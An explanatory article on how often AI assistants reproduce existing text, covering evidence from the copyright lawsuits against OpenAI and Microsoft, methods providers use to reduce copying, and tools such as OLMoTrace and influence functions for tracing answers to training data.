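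Microsoft says that these 8.2 million conversations mentioned the publishers' websites, which made copied news more likely to turn up. The rate of one in 138 is therefore probably well above the rate for Copilot as a whole. Microsoft argues that this selection makes the low numbers reassuring. That is reasonable for news but not for books, because conversations that mention news sites are not an obvious place to look for passages from novels.

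A run of 16 words in a news answer could be a reporter's own sentence, or a headline or politician's statement that dozens of outlets printed. The publishers apply a stricter test to a different question: whether an article was in the companies' training data. According to the marketing news site PPC Land, the Times and the Daily News papers first remove quoted material. They then require both a shared 16-word sequence and a match for 80% of the article's three-word sequences, so a single shared sentence would not be enough.

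### What the models can reproduce when someone tries

The experts also tried to extract text deliberately and got much longer passages. Shan gave OpenAI's models extracts from the authors' books, often hundreds of words long, and asked them to continue. OpenAI says that this took more than 5.3 million prompts and that 0.53% of them worked, which would be about 28,000 successes. Only three passages exceeded 300 words, all from a book by Martin. The longest was 1,899 consecutive words of *A Game of Thrones*.

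The publishers' experts used over 250 million prompts, along with models and settings that ChatGPT's users can't access. OpenAI says the experts recovered parts of fewer than 2.6% of the articles in question and, on average, less than 4.4% of the text of those articles. OpenAI's expert asked about 710 randomly chosen articles without trying to force a copy, and found no copies in more than 68,000 answers. When the expert tried to force copies of 19 articles, ChatGPT reproduced an average of 2.3% of their text.

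OpenAI argues that no ordinary user would go to such lengths, and the chat logs support this. But the experiments show that a low rate in the logs does not measure what a model has memorized.

### Why one in a million and 10% can both be right

Experts who searched the logs of 20 million conversations found 14 passages, while the research on overlap found that 7% to 15% of the text in assistants' answers already existed on the web. The two rates measure different things, and four differences account for most of the gap.

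The biggest difference is probably what the researchers searched for. The overlap study counted any match between an answer and 10 terabytes of web pages. The experts in the lawsuit looked only for their clients' or opponents' works. If o1-mini's copied passage about black holes had appeared in the court's sample, the experts would not have counted it, because the encyclopedia it resembles does not belong to a plaintiff.

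The overlap study counted matches of at least 50 characters, whereas Microsoft's 16-word threshold is about 95 characters and its 30-word threshold about 175. Only about 2.5% of answers in the overlap study had a match of 100 characters, so raising its minimum to about 16 words would remove most answers from the count, regardless of whose text they matched.

Third, the units differ. An overlap rate is a share of characters, while the log results are counts of passages, responses or records, usually divided by the number of conversations. Conversations in the ChatGPT sample averaged almost five answers, so OpenAI's 14 book passages amount to one passage per 6.8 million answers.

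A single answer shows how these differences combine. Take the earlier example of a 2,000-character answer with an overlap rate of 12%, made up of matches of 120, 60 and 60 characters. In words, these are about 20, 10 and 10 long. Here is how the same answer would fare in the searches of Copilot:

- If all three strings came from one of the authors' novels, a search for 30 matching words would find nothing, and the answer would count as zero.
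- If they came from an article in The New York Times that Copilot had fetched, a search for 16 matching words would find the longest one and count one record. The other two strings would make no difference.
- If they came from Wikipedia or a programming tutorial, both searches would count zero.

A million conversations of such answers could therefore have an average overlap of 12% and no copies by the experts' count. If the answer instead contained a single 240-character passage from a novel, its overlap rate would still be 12%, but the passage, at about 41 words, would count as a copy in the search for books.

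The last difference is the filter that OpenAI uses to check answers against passages its models are prone to copy. It targets the kind of text the experts were looking for, but would not catch most stock phrases or standard code. Some of the conversations probably predate the filter, since the sample starts in December 2022 and OpenAI had collected tens of millions of chats from before the filter by June 2023.

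What people ask for partly explains the low overlap with the plaintiffs' works. OpenAI says that over 95% of the Times articles in the case are from before November 2015 and two-thirds are from before 1981. Few people would ask an assistant anything that would call up a sports report from 1941. A general scarcity of copied text in real conversations can't explain the low overlap, because the overlap study found about as much copied text in real conversations as in answers to its own prompts.

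The logs are good evidence that ChatGPT rarely gave its users recognisable passages from these books and articles. But they are almost no help to a student who wants to know whether a paragraph about black holes is in someone else's words.

### What the sample may have missed

The publishers say that the 20 million conversations are not a fair sample, and in July 2026 they asked the court for sanctions, or penalties, against OpenAI over its handling of the evidence. Their first complaint is that OpenAI deleted billions of conversations after the Times sued in December 2023, and continued after Wang ordered it in May 2025 to keep all logs it would otherwise delete. They also say that it made tens of billions more unsearchable by compressing them, and destroyed almost all records from its API, the service through which other companies' software uses its models.

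The publishers say OpenAI replaced over a million of the conversations they had selected because the originals had been deleted, and another 731,402 because of a processing error. By their count, the replacements make up 10% of the sample. They argue that the resulting sample has too few conversations in which ChatGPT searched the web, which are the ones most likely to repeat recent news.

Replacing 10% of a sample would not normally change a count of 24 very much. To raise it to 240, the two million missing conversations would have needed to contain copies at about 90 times the rate of the rest. The complete absence of temporary chats and API use from the sample is a more serious gap. People may use temporary chats for things they would rather not keep, and businesses may use the API to process whole articles. The 20 million conversations cannot show how often copying occurs in either.

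Redactions caused further problems. OpenAI first delivered the sample in December 2025 with 19 billion redactions made by an AI tool, and Wang called it "unusable". A second version in January 2026 had fewer redactions, but the publishers say it still hides their names and web domains in places. A redaction in the middle of a copied sentence also splits it into two shorter strings, which a search for long matches could miss.

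The publishers' most serious accusation is that OpenAI misled the court about what it could search. OpenAI repeatedly said it had no tool for finding the publishers' text in its logs. According to News Plaintiffs, an OpenAI witness admitted in April 2026 that an internal effort called Project Giraffe had built such tools and gathered 78 million conversations, stripped of personal details, by June 2023. Much of the testimony is blacked out in the public version, including most of what Giraffe found.

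OpenAI disputes this account. In its response that August, it said the publishers were trying to "rewrite history" and wanted an "end run around proving their case", as quoted in MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026). The company said it had spent hundreds of hours and millions of dollars on discovery. Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs’ Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026) reports that OpenAI argued the publishers had mischaracterised events and were objecting to routine practice in a large lawsuit. OpenAI had earlier told the court that Giraffe was designed to answer a different question from the publishers', but acknowledged that the two were closely related.

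### The conversations from before the filter

Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reported that in March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over another 88 million logs, all from before OpenAI introduced its filter. These appear to be the 78 million Giraffe conversations and a second collection of 10 million that the publishers describe. They could show how often ChatGPT copied without the filter.

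The public figures are only suggestive. The new logs, which contain earlier conversations, and the original sample of 20 million total 108 million conversations. The authors' side found its 31 book passages in that same number of conversations, so its search presumably covered both sets. Even if all 31 came from the earlier conversations, the rate there would be about 0.35 per million, half the rate OpenAI's expert found in the original sample, some of which the filter had checked.

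The comparison can't rule out that the filter made a difference, because the two searches used different methods and the authors' side may have applied a stricter definition of a copy. OpenAI also didn't assemble the 88 million conversations as a random sample for the court. The publishers say the set includes no chats in which ChatGPT fetched web pages, so it can't be used to measure how often ChatGPT copied articles that way. A fair comparison would apply one method to both sets and report the results separately.

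### Where the case stands

On September 4, 2026, OpenAI, Microsoft, the publishers and the authors all asked Stein to decide major parts of the case without a trial. OpenAI and Microsoft argue that training on the works was fair use, the US legal rule that allows some copying without permission. The Authors Guild and the other authors want a ruling that the companies infringed their copyrights by pirating books and copying them for training.

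The publishers' motion does not give their own account of ChatGPT's answers. PPC Land reports that they are seeking judgment over copied output only against Microsoft for now, because they think the matter is not ready for decision against OpenAI until the court rules on sanctions. By the time they filed their first reports, the experts for all sides had together identified 68 alleged copies in 108 million conversations. OpenAI's expert argues that users would have recognised the source of most of the copies.

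If the court grants the sanctions the publishers want, OpenAI won't be able to rely on the 20 million conversations. The court would also declare that ChatGPT's logs contain, or would have contained, "substantial and systematic" copying of the publishers' work. The jury would have to accept that finding, but because it would be a penalty for missing evidence, it would not show how often copying occurred.

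OpenAI repeated its count of 24 passages when it opposed the publishers' motion on October 23, 2026. *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026), published by PayAuthors the next day, reports that the court had not yet ruled. A decision may not settle the dispute over the logs. OpenAI argues that Stein can find its training lawful without deciding whether any particular answer infringed copyright, since each answer would need its own analysis.

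## How providers reduce copying and block it during generation

AI companies can try to prevent copying before or during training, or while a model generates its answer. In its September 2026 books brief, OpenAI says it removes repeated text from the training corpus, limits how soon the same excerpt can recur during training, trains the model to refuse requests for copyrighted text, and checks answers against an index of known passages as the model generates them. The case covers models from GPT-3 to GPT-4o mini, so OpenAI may treat its newer models differently.

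OpenAI calls these measures "highly effective", citing the few book passages its expert found in ChatGPT's logs. News Plaintiffs dispute the sample behind that count, and it's impossible to tell from the count how much each measure contributed. OpenAI designed the measures to keep copyrighted text out of answers, which is a narrower aim than telling readers whose words they are reading. Apart from a refusal, none of the four measures gives users any information about an answer's wording.

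### Removing repeated text before training

OpenAI says it has removed duplicates from its training data since at least 2019, when it was working on GPT-2, because models memorize repeated text most readily. For GPT-3 it added "fuzzy" deduplication, which also finds near-copies. These methods compare whole documents, so they can miss a passage that appears thousands of times in otherwise different documents, such as a paragraph from a popular novel quoted in many reviews. For later models, OpenAI therefore also searched for repeated phrases inside documents.

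Deduplication can't catch everything. OpenAI acknowledges that nothing in the first stage of training distinguishes an idiom or the Gettysburg Address from a popular copyrighted passage, since all of them occur often. *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) points out that even perfect deduplication leaves one copy of each text, which a model may still memorize. The long matches that Barmina and colleagues found for strings occurring only once in the corpus support this.

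Developers can also create repetition by training on the same corpus more than once. OpenAI says its software avoids returning to an excerpt until it has used all the other data. This spaces out the repeats but doesn't determine how many there are. OpenAI also uses two standard techniques, dropout and weight decay, that encourage a model to learn general patterns rather than the peculiarities of single examples.

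A stricter method, differential privacy, limits how much any one training example can affect the model's weights. In 2022, Ippolito and colleagues called it the gold standard but wrote that it produced worse models and that no leading large language model used it.

In one test, further training on other text had only a small effect on what a model had memorized. Barmina and colleagues compared Comma with DFM Decoder, the version of Comma trained further on mostly Danish text. When the models received the openings of documents from Comma's English corpus, 13.6% of Comma's texts contained a long match to that corpus, compared with 11.4% of DFM Decoder's. The extra training was only 1.5% as long as the original, and a third of it reused the English corpus, so longer training on entirely new text might have removed more.

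A user can't see any of this work, whether it succeeded or failed.

### Training a model to refuse

After the first stage of training, developers train a model further to behave as an assistant. OpenAI uses this stage to teach its models to recognise and refuse requests for copyrighted content. It says in a brief that internal evaluations found the training "enormously successful", but gives no figures. *Exploring Memorization and Copyright Violation in Frontier LLMs* (2024), a study from outside OpenAI, measured how much of existing articles various models would reproduce. It had to exclude articles for which GPT and Claude models refused or a filter blocked the output.

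A refusal at least tells users that they asked for something the assistant won't reproduce. But whether the assistant refuses depends on the request. The prompt for an encyclopedia article about black holes didn't ask for anyone's text, so training a model to refuse requests for existing text would not have covered it. Refusal training therefore protects better against deliberate extraction than against reproduction in ordinary use.

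### Training a model to choose other words

Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2025), in *ParaPO*, tried to reduce copying in all of a model's writing. They began by finding text that the model had memorized. They gave it the first 64 tokens of each of a million web documents, compared its next 32 tokens with the original, and kept the 16,000 passages it reproduced most closely. A larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, then paraphrased each passage. Finally, the researchers trained the first model on these pairs to make the paraphrase more probable and the memorized passage less probable. For a memorized passage x and its paraphrase y, training reduces this quantity:

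loss = −log σ(β × [log(P_new(y) ÷ P_old(y)) − log(P_new(x) ÷ P_old(x))])

P_old is the probability the model gave a text before this training, and P_new is the probability it gives now. The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a scaling factor. The loss falls when y gains probability relative to x, compared with the probability each had before this training.

The researchers applied the method to Llama 3.1 8B, a base model, and to Tulu 3 8B, an assistant built from it. They tested copying with web and book passages they hadn't used for training, counting how often the model matched more than half of the continuation. For stories, poems and speeches, they measured the share of 11-grams (sequences of 11 words or word pieces) that also occurred in The Pile. They also asked for the openings of public-domain books and poems to see whether the model could still quote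 on request.

| Model | Web passages copied | Book passages copied | Overlap in creative writing | Requested quotations recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.4% | 15.6% | 17.3% | 26.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B with ParaPO | 21.6% | 1.6% | 12.9% | 1.5% |
| Tulu 3 8B | 19.9% | 1.2% | 8.7% | 28.0% |
| Tulu 3 8B, told not to copy | 16.0% | 1.0% | 8.4% | 17.3% |
| Tulu 3 8B with ParaPO | 15.7% | 0.0% | 5.5% | 5.5% |
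| Tulu 3 8B with switchable ParaPO, copying off | 7.6% | 0.6% | 6.3% | 10.5% |
| Tulu 3 8B with switchable ParaPO, copying on | 16.1% | 0.4% | 8.6% | 27.5% |

ParaPO nearly eliminated copying from books in the base model and cut overlap in creative writing by about a quarter. It also nearly eliminated the model's ability to quote. This is a serious loss, because someone who asks for the opening of *A Tale of Two Cities* wants Dickens's words. Quotations and unwanted copies come from the same memorized text, so training against copying tends to damage quotation.

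To solve this, the researchers added a switch to the system prompt. During training, they paired the line "Copying: No" with a preference for the paraphrase and "Copying: Yes" with a preference for the original. They also mixed in general training examples to protect the model's other abilities. With copying on, Tulu 3 recalled almost as many quotations as before. With copying off, it copied far fewer web passages, but its score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of how well a model follows instructions, fell from 32.8 to 23.9. An instruction alone barely changed the overlap in Tulu's creative writing, whereas originality prompts had a stronger effect on the assistants discussed earlier.

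The table also helps with a question Barmina and colleagues left open, whether assistant training makes copying more or less common. Tulu 3 copied much less than the base model it came from, even before ParaPO. This is only one model, but the result suggests that tests on base models may overestimate how much assistants copy.

ParaPO seems to suppress regurgitation without removing the memorized text, since the switchable model can still quote. Most of the reduction was in long matches, while overlap in 5-grams hardly changed. Chen and colleagues speculate that the model learns to depart from a memorized passage after producing part of it. If so, a reader could get a few copied words followed by a paraphrase of the rest.

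Chen and colleagues also compared ParaPO with unlearning, which trains a model to forget a particular collection. Unlearning a set of books nearly eliminated copying from those books but had little effect on copying in creative writing. ParaPO reduced copying more broadly, but they tested it only on models of up to 8 billion weights, and larger models memorize more.

Other researchers add a component to a finished model instead of retraining it. *An Information Bottleneck for Post-hoc Memorization Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) inserts a layer that restricts the information passing through the model. In *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026), Zhang, Shang and Li use a probe to detect internal activity associated with verbatim recall. They correct that activity to suppress copying, but only when the probe's signal is strong. A developer could in principle use the same signal to warn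 the reader.

### How a Bloom filter recognises text

OpenAI's last measure is a filter that screens answers as the model generates them. Comparing each answer with the whole training corpus would take too long, so the company uses a Bloom filter, a compact record of which sequences belong to a collection. The filter is a long row of bits, all initially 0, and contains no readable text. It works like this:

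1. The developer chooses a sequence length, such as 10 tokens, and divides the passages to be indexed into overlapping sequences of that length.
2. Several hash functions, which are fixed formulas, each convert a sequence into a position in the row. The same sequence always gives the same positions.
3. The software changes the bits at those positions to 1.
4. While the model writes, the software applies the same formulas to each new sequence and looks up the bits. If any bit is 0, the sequence can't be in the index. If all of them are 1, the software treats the sequence as a match.

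Suppose a filter has three hash functions, and an indexed sequence from a novel sets bits 3, 11 and 17. If the model writes that sequence, the software finds 1s at all three positions and reports a match. A different sequence might map to bits 3, 8 and 17. If bit 8 is still 0, that sequence is definitely not in the index. But a third sequence, which nobody has written before, might map to three bits that other passages have already set, and the software would report a match by mistake.

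A Bloom filter therefore never misses a sequence that is in its index, but it sometimes reports one that isn't. The developer can estimate how often this happens:

false-positive rate ≈ (1 − e^(−kn/m))^k

Here n is the number of indexed sequences, m the number of bits and k the number of hash functions. After the developer has added all n sequences, the chance that a given bit is still 0 is about e^(−kn/m), so the chance that it is 1 is about 1 − e^(−kn/m). A false match occurs only if all k bits checked are 1.

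With 10 bits per entry and 7 hash functions, kn/m is 0.7. The chance that a bit is 1 is 1 − e^(−0.7), or about 0.503, so the filter would wrongly match 0.503⁷, or about 0.8%, of new sequences. An answer of about 300 tokens needs about 300 checks. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.992³⁰⁰, so the filter would wrongly flag about 9 in 10 such answers.

Doubling the memory largely solves this. With 20 bits per entry and 14 hash functions, the false-positive rate falls to about 0.007%, and the filter would wrongly flag roughly 2% of answers, which is still a lot for a service that writes billions of them.

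A developer can also ignore isolated matches. *Certified Mitigation of Worst-Case LLM Copyright Infringement* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that indexes sequences of 25 characters and joins consecutive matches into one quotation. A copied passage of 150 characters produces 126 consecutive matches, whereas a single false match looks like a quotation of only 25 characters, which is too short for the system to act on. Requiring even two matches in a row would reduce a 0.8% error rate to about 0.007%, again assuming independent errors. OpenAI's brief doesn't give its filter's settings, so these rates illustrate the method and don't describe ChatGPT.

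### Why the index covers only some passages

Ippolito and colleagues built a Bloom filter for The Pile, an 800-gigabyte text dataset. A filter covering every 10-token sequence would have taken up 40.5 gigabytes. They reduced it to 1.6 gigabytes by including only repeated sequences, which are the most likely to be memorized.

The corpora for commercial models are much larger. A corpus of a trillion words has up to a trillion sequences, one starting at each word. At 10 bits per sequence, the filter would need about 1.25 terabytes, and at 20 bits it would need about 2.5 terabytes. The software would have to check the filter for every token of every answer.

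A complete index would use more memory than a partial one, and it would also correctly match many sequences that nobody wants to block, such as idioms, names of institutions and standard legal wording. Requiring longer matches reduces this problem, but it also lets longer copies through.

OpenAI filled its index with sequences that internal tests had shown were more likely to be regurgitated. This is a sensible use of limited space, but the filter will never block a passage that the tests missed. Project Giraffe might show how well the tests found passages prone to regurgitation. *Judge Seeks Clarity On OpenAI's 'Project Giraffe' For IP Suit* (Moreno, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs describe it as an effort to identify and block infringing outputs. Exact-match filters also miss altered copies, according to both Ippolito and colleagues and *SoK* (2023), a survey of research on memorization.

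### What happens after a match

The developer decides what the assistant does when a filter finds a match, and this determines whether the user learns about the match. The system that Ippolito and colleagues built rules out the token that would complete a known sequence and has the model choose another. The answer continues without a pause or notice, so the user may receive most of a passage with a few words changed and not be able to tell that the filter changed them.

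*Certified Mitigation of Worst-Case LLM Copyright Infringement* describes BloomScrub, a system that sends long quotations to a model for rewriting, then checks the result and repeats if necessary. If a long quotation remains after a set number of attempts, the system can decline to answer. The researchers tested it by asking models to continue news articles. In one collection, the longest match between any answer and the original continuation fell from 542 characters to 54, and ratings of the answers' relevance barely changed.

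This is impressive copyright protection, but it may leave a student worse off, because a plagiarism checker is more likely to find a 542-character copy than a paraphrase.

Google's Gemini models can stop in the middle of an answer. Google's developer reference *GenerateContentResponse* lists "RECITATION" as one reason for stopping, meaning that the content may be recited from a source. It also describes citations for particular parts of an answer, with fields for the start and end of the matching text and for the source's address, title, licence and publication date. These fields cover most of what a reader would need to know, but they go to the developer's software, and the reader sees them only if the developer displays them.

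In its *Troubleshooting guide*, Google tells developers that the stopped output "may resemble certain data", and suggests making the prompt as unique as possible and raising the temperature, a setting that makes less likely tokens more common. This advice mainly helps developers get an answer. Another attempt may well succeed, but they won't necessarily learn what the first answer resembled.

The stop can also interrupt legitimate work. In a forum post titled *finishReason*, the developer of a legal assistant reports that Gemini repeatedly cut off answers about contracts and court reports that users had uploaded. Those users saw only a generic error. In *Encountering the finishReason*, another developer describes the same problem when extracting text from documents the developer had permission to use, and says that some of the stopped responses included a link to a matching web page. If the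 link was right, the filter had correctly found that the text existed elsewhere but could not detect that the user wanted an exact copy.

### GitHub's links to matching code

GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant separate from the Microsoft Copilot in the lawsuit, has moved from blocking matches towards showing them. Before most people had used the product, GitHub (2021) examined 453,780 Python suggestions it had made to nearly 300 employees. A software search for overlaps of at least 60 "words" with the training code, counting each punctuation mark as a word, found 473. The researcher then removed near-duplicates, repetitive sequences, standard lists and code with only one obvious form, leaving 41 genuine recitations.

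Copilot recited training data about once for every 10 weeks in which an employee used it for Python. That is rare for one person, but a million people using it at the same rate would receive about 100,000 recitations a week. All 41 recited passages occurred in at least 10 training files, and 35 of them occurred in more than 100. Copilot tended to recite near the start of a file, when it had little of the user's code to work from.

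The researcher compared this with reciting a poem and said, "I know when I'm quoting." The researcher concluded that Copilot should tell users when a suggestion contained copied code, so they could look up its background and either give credit or decide not to use it.

In June 2022, GitHub began letting users block suggestions with at least 150 characters that matched public code, ignoring whitespace. A few months later, GitHub's *Preview* (2022) said that blocking didn't suit every situation and promised a list of matching repositories. GitHub (2023) then began testing references that showed where matching code appeared and under which licences. When the feature became generally available, GitHub presented it as a choice between blocking matches and allowing them with a notice.

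GitHub says in its current documentation that Copilot compares each suggestion and its surrounding code, about 150 characters in total, with an index of public repositories on GitHub. Typically, under 1% of suggestions match. The index can miss new code because GitHub refreshes it only every few months, and it doesn't include private repositories or code hosted elsewhere.

When Copilot blocked a response in Visual Studio, Microsoft's programming environment, because it matched public code, users used to see only an error message with that reason. They got neither the code nor its source. A newer notice links to the similar code, so users can read the original and decide what to do (Microsoft, 2024).

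Google takes a similar approach in its coding tools. Google's *How Gemini Code Assist works* says the assistant cites existing code when it quotes from it at length. But when the same content is on several pages, Google tries to link to a popular one, according to its *Generative Code Assistance* page. The linked page may therefore be a copy, and a user who credits it could be crediting the wrong person.

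GitHub's references are also easy to overlook. In Copilot Chat, the link appears with the answer. When Copilot suggests code as a programmer types, it logs a reference only after the programmer accepts the suggestion. The log entry gives the file and line, the addresses of the matching code, and any licence found. Copilot doesn't check suggestions that the programmer has altered. When it works as an agent and writes code on its own, it puts the references in the session log, so someone who reviews only the finished code may never see them.

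## Tracing an answer back to existing text

GitHub can link a suggestion to matching code because it has an index of that code. Readers can trace ordinary prose in a similar way for a few models whose developers publish the whole training corpus. The best-known tool is OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit, runs on its website for its OLMo models. When the user turns it on, it highlights the parts of an answer that occur word for word in the training data and lists the documents that contain them in a panel. Clicking a highlight narrows the list to documents with that phrase. For most web documents, the user can also see a longer excerpt and the address of the original page.

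Liu and colleagues built OLMoTrace to search the full training data of OLMo 2 32B, which contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. In a test on 98 internal Ai2 conversations, where answers averaged 458 tokens, the search took an average of 4.46 seconds on a server without graphics processors. OLMoTrace runs after the model has finished writing, so unlike a live filter, it doesn't change the answer.

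### Searching trillions of tokens

Reading the whole corpus for every phrase would take far too long, so OLMoTrace uses a suffix array. This is a list of every position in the corpus, in alphabetical order of the text that starts there. For a corpus containing only "the cat sat on the mat", the list would be:

1. cat sat on the mat
2. mat
3. on the mat
4. sat on the mat
5. the cat sat on the mat
6. the mat

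All occurrences of a phrase are next to each other in this list. The software can find them by checking the middle entry, ruling out half of the list, and repeating with the half that remains. For a trillion entries, this takes about 40 steps.

The list is also useful when the corpus contains only part of a phrase. Suppose an answer includes "the cat slept", which would come between entries 5 and 6. Entry 5 shares the words "the cat" with it, and entry 6 shares only "the". One of these two neighbours always has the longest match, which here is "the cat". A single search therefore finds the longest match from a given starting point, and OLMoTrace runs one search for each token in the answer.

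The speed requires a very large index. Barmina and colleagues needed 52 terabytes for their index of OLMo 3's training data, and building it took 60,000 to 70,000 hours of processor time.

### One sentence, step by step

The following invented sentence has 40 tokens if each word, number and punctuation mark counts as one:

"The stone lighthouse at the edge of the bay dates from 1871. On clear nights, even in winter, herring boat crews more than twenty miles out to sea could see its lamp."

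OLMoTrace first finds the longest match from each position, without splitting words or continuing past the end of a sentence. It then discards any match that lies inside a longer one. Suppose this leaves the five spans in the table below and some shorter runs of common words.

Showing every span would cover the answer in highlights, so OLMoTrace keeps one for every 20 tokens of the answer, rounding up. It would therefore keep two from this sentence. It chooses the spans with the lowest score, which is the product of how often each token occurs in the corpus:

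score = f₁ × f₂ × … × fₙ

Suppose, for simplicity, that "lighthouse", "bay", "lamp", "decks", "herring" and "boats" each make up one token in 100,000, and every other token here makes up one in 100.

| Matching span | Tokens | Score | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "lighthouse at the edge of the bay" | 7 | 10⁻²⁰ | No |
| "dates from 1871, and" | 5 | 10⁻¹⁰ | No |
| "on clear nights its lamp was visible from the decks of herring boats" | 13 | 10⁻³⁸ | Yes |
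| "the decks of herring boats more than twenty miles" | 9 | 10⁻²⁷ | Yes |
| "more than twenty miles out to sea, even in winter." | 12 | 10⁻²⁴ | No |

OLMoTrace drops the 12-token span and keeps a 9-token one because the shorter span has rarer words. Liu and colleagues also tried keeping the longest spans, but the resulting documents were less relevant.

Next, OLMoTrace retrieves up to 10 documents for each remaining span. Suppose it finds the first span on three local history sites and the second in a fisherman's memoir. Both spans include "the decks of herring boats", so OLMoTrace merges them into one highlight that runs from "on clear nights" to "twenty miles". Finally, it ranks the documents by how well their words match the user's question and the whole answer, and marks the more relevant ones in stronger colours.

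The merged highlight is misleading here because no document contains all 17 tokens. SimpleTrace, which Barmina and colleagues wrote for their tests of copying, merges spans only if the combined text occurs in the corpus, so it would keep these two spans separate. It can also match text across sentence boundaries, whereas OLMoTrace splits a copied paragraph into separate sentences.

SimpleTrace checks large batches of text instead of single answers. Liu and colleagues describe the core of OLMoTrace as open source, but Barmina and colleagues found that Ai2 had released only a wrapper for the search engine, so they based SimpleTrace on the published description. To test it, they gave it 360 passages from the three corpora they had indexed. It found all 360 and returned the original document for 357. The other three each occurred in more than 10 documents, and the original was not among the 10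 that SimpleTrace retrieved.

### What a match shows

A match proves that the words occur in the training corpus, but not that the model copied them from the document on screen. Short matches are especially weak evidence. Barmina and colleagues prompted models with everyday and related sentences that did not occur in the training data, yet the longest string each sentence shared with that data averaged 6.5 to 8 tokens.

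In *Olmo 3 is a fully open LLM*, Willison (2025), a software developer, describes asking Olmo 3 to write his conference bio. The model wrongly stated that he had co-founded the AI company Cohere and worked at Anthropic. OLMoTrace matched phrases such as "is a software engineer and entrepreneur based in", which came from a page about someone else, and none of the documents it highlighted were related to him. The matches were accurate, but they didn't help explain where the false claims came from.

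Ai2's own evaluation suggests that irrelevant documents are common. An expert rated the first five documents for each of the 98 conversations from 0 (a different topic) to 3 (a direct match in topic and scope). The average was 1.90 for the first document and 1.43 for all five. The expert rated an early version, which Ai2 then improved using GPT-4o to judge relevance. GPT-4o rated 55% of the first five documents relevant in the final version, up from 47%.

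Even a relevant document may not be the original source. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, a story in the style of Tolkien contains the line "I'm going on an adventure", and OLMoTrace finds it in a piece of fan fiction about hobbits. The fan writer could easily have taken the line from somewhere else. In another example, the match is a correct calculation from a maths problem, which many people would write exactly the same way.

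Liu and colleagues suggest using OLMoTrace to check facts, since a reader can open the matching page and judge its reliability. But they warn against treating matching documents as supporting evidence or citations. The warning is sensible because a false statement on an unreliable website produces the same kind of highlight as a true one in an encyclopedia.

### Copies with a few words changed

Like any exact search, OLMoTrace can miss altered copies. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a test of OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables and other identifiers. OLMoTrace did well on 7-token snippets, which rarely contained a renamed identifier. On snippets of more than 15 tokens, it ranked the true source first far less often than another method did. Each new name broke the match, leaving only short fragments that also occurred in many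 other programs.

Searches that tolerate changes are now possible on a similar scale. Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues (2026), in *SoftMatcha 2*, describe a tool that searches 1.4 trillion tokens for a phrase while allowing different, extra or missing words. It completes 95% of these searches in under 0.28 seconds. The tool represents each word as a list of numbers, so that words used in similar ways have similar lists. For two phrases of equal length, it compares the words in pairs and combines their similarities:

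similarity = 1 − log_β [1 + Σ(β^(1 − cᵢ) − 1)]

Here cᵢ is the similarity of the i-th pair of words, with 1 meaning identical, and β is 10,000. The result stays close to the similarity of the worst pair, so one badly matched word lowers the score even if the others match well. For example, the similarity is 0.63 for "gold" and "bronze" and 0.85 for "medal" and "medals", which gives 0.62 for "gold medal" and "bronze medals".

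The number of similar phrases grows very quickly with the length of the search phrase. SoftMatcha 2 therefore builds each candidate phrase one word at a time and abandons it if the sequence of words so far does not appear in the corpus.

Yoneda and colleagues used the tool to find test questions in training data that exact searches had missed. It could also find a copied sentence with a few words substituted, but it would return some sentences with different meanings too, such as one about a bronze medal when the search was for one about a gold medal. Because it matches words in order, it could still miss a paraphrase that rearranges the sentence.

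### Which documents influenced the answer

The direct way to find out whether a document influenced an answer would be to train the model again without it, but doing this for every document would be impossibly expensive. Influence functions estimate the effect using the finished model:

influence ≈ g_answer · H⁻¹ · g_training

Each g is a gradient, a list of numbers that describes how a small change to each of the model's weights would affect its prediction of a text. If the gradients for a training document and an answer are similar, learning from the document probably made the answer more likely. H⁻¹ adjusts for how much each change would affect the model's performance on its training data.

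Every gradient for a model with 8 billion weights has billions of numbers. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, compressed each one to 65,536 numbers so they could compare an answer with all 365 million passages in their model's training corpus. Their index still took up 87 terabytes, and OLMo 2's corpus has almost nine times as many documents.

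More recent work needs fewer resources but has not solved the problem. In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) cut storage by a factor of up to 20 and applied their method to a model with 70 billion weights. However, they searched only 3.8 million examples from a later stage of training, while a full corpus has billions of documents. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes influence functions as intractable at the scale of its models. Its system instead looks for training text with a similar meaning, so it does not estimate how that text affected the answer.

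The passage that most influences a model's answer is often not one that a writer would want to cite. Chang and colleagues compared their method for finding influential passages with an ordinary keyword search on 5,415 facts. The keyword search's first 10 results included a passage stating the fact for 84.5% of the facts, compared with 51.5% for the influence method. But when the researchers trained the model for one more step on each retrieved passage, those from the influence method made the correct answer 2.11 percentage points more likely on average, compared with 0.83 points for those from the keyword search.

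In one case, the model correctly answered that Alemayehu Shumye had died in Addis Ababa. The passage that most influenced this answer was about a political scientist in California with the same first name. The model may have guessed the city because the name is Ethiopian. The passage helps to explain the answer, but it would be useless as a source.

Influence functions also work less well on widely copied text. If a licence appears on thousands of pages, removing one page would hardly affect the model, so each page could have almost no influence even though the model learned the licence from all of them together.

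Liu and colleagues assume that training documents that share wording with an answer are likely to have influenced it. In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared 12 tracing methods, including some based on shared words and some based on gradients. They tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two training documents another method would rank higher. Between word-based and gradient-based methods, these predictions were right at most about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

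This is a good reason not to treat shared wording as a general measure of influence. It is weaker evidence about long copies, because Schoenegger and Roth studied examples used to teach a model how to respond to requests, where the aim is not to memorize the wording. If an answer contains a thousand characters of an encyclopedia article, shared wording is probably a much better guide to influence.

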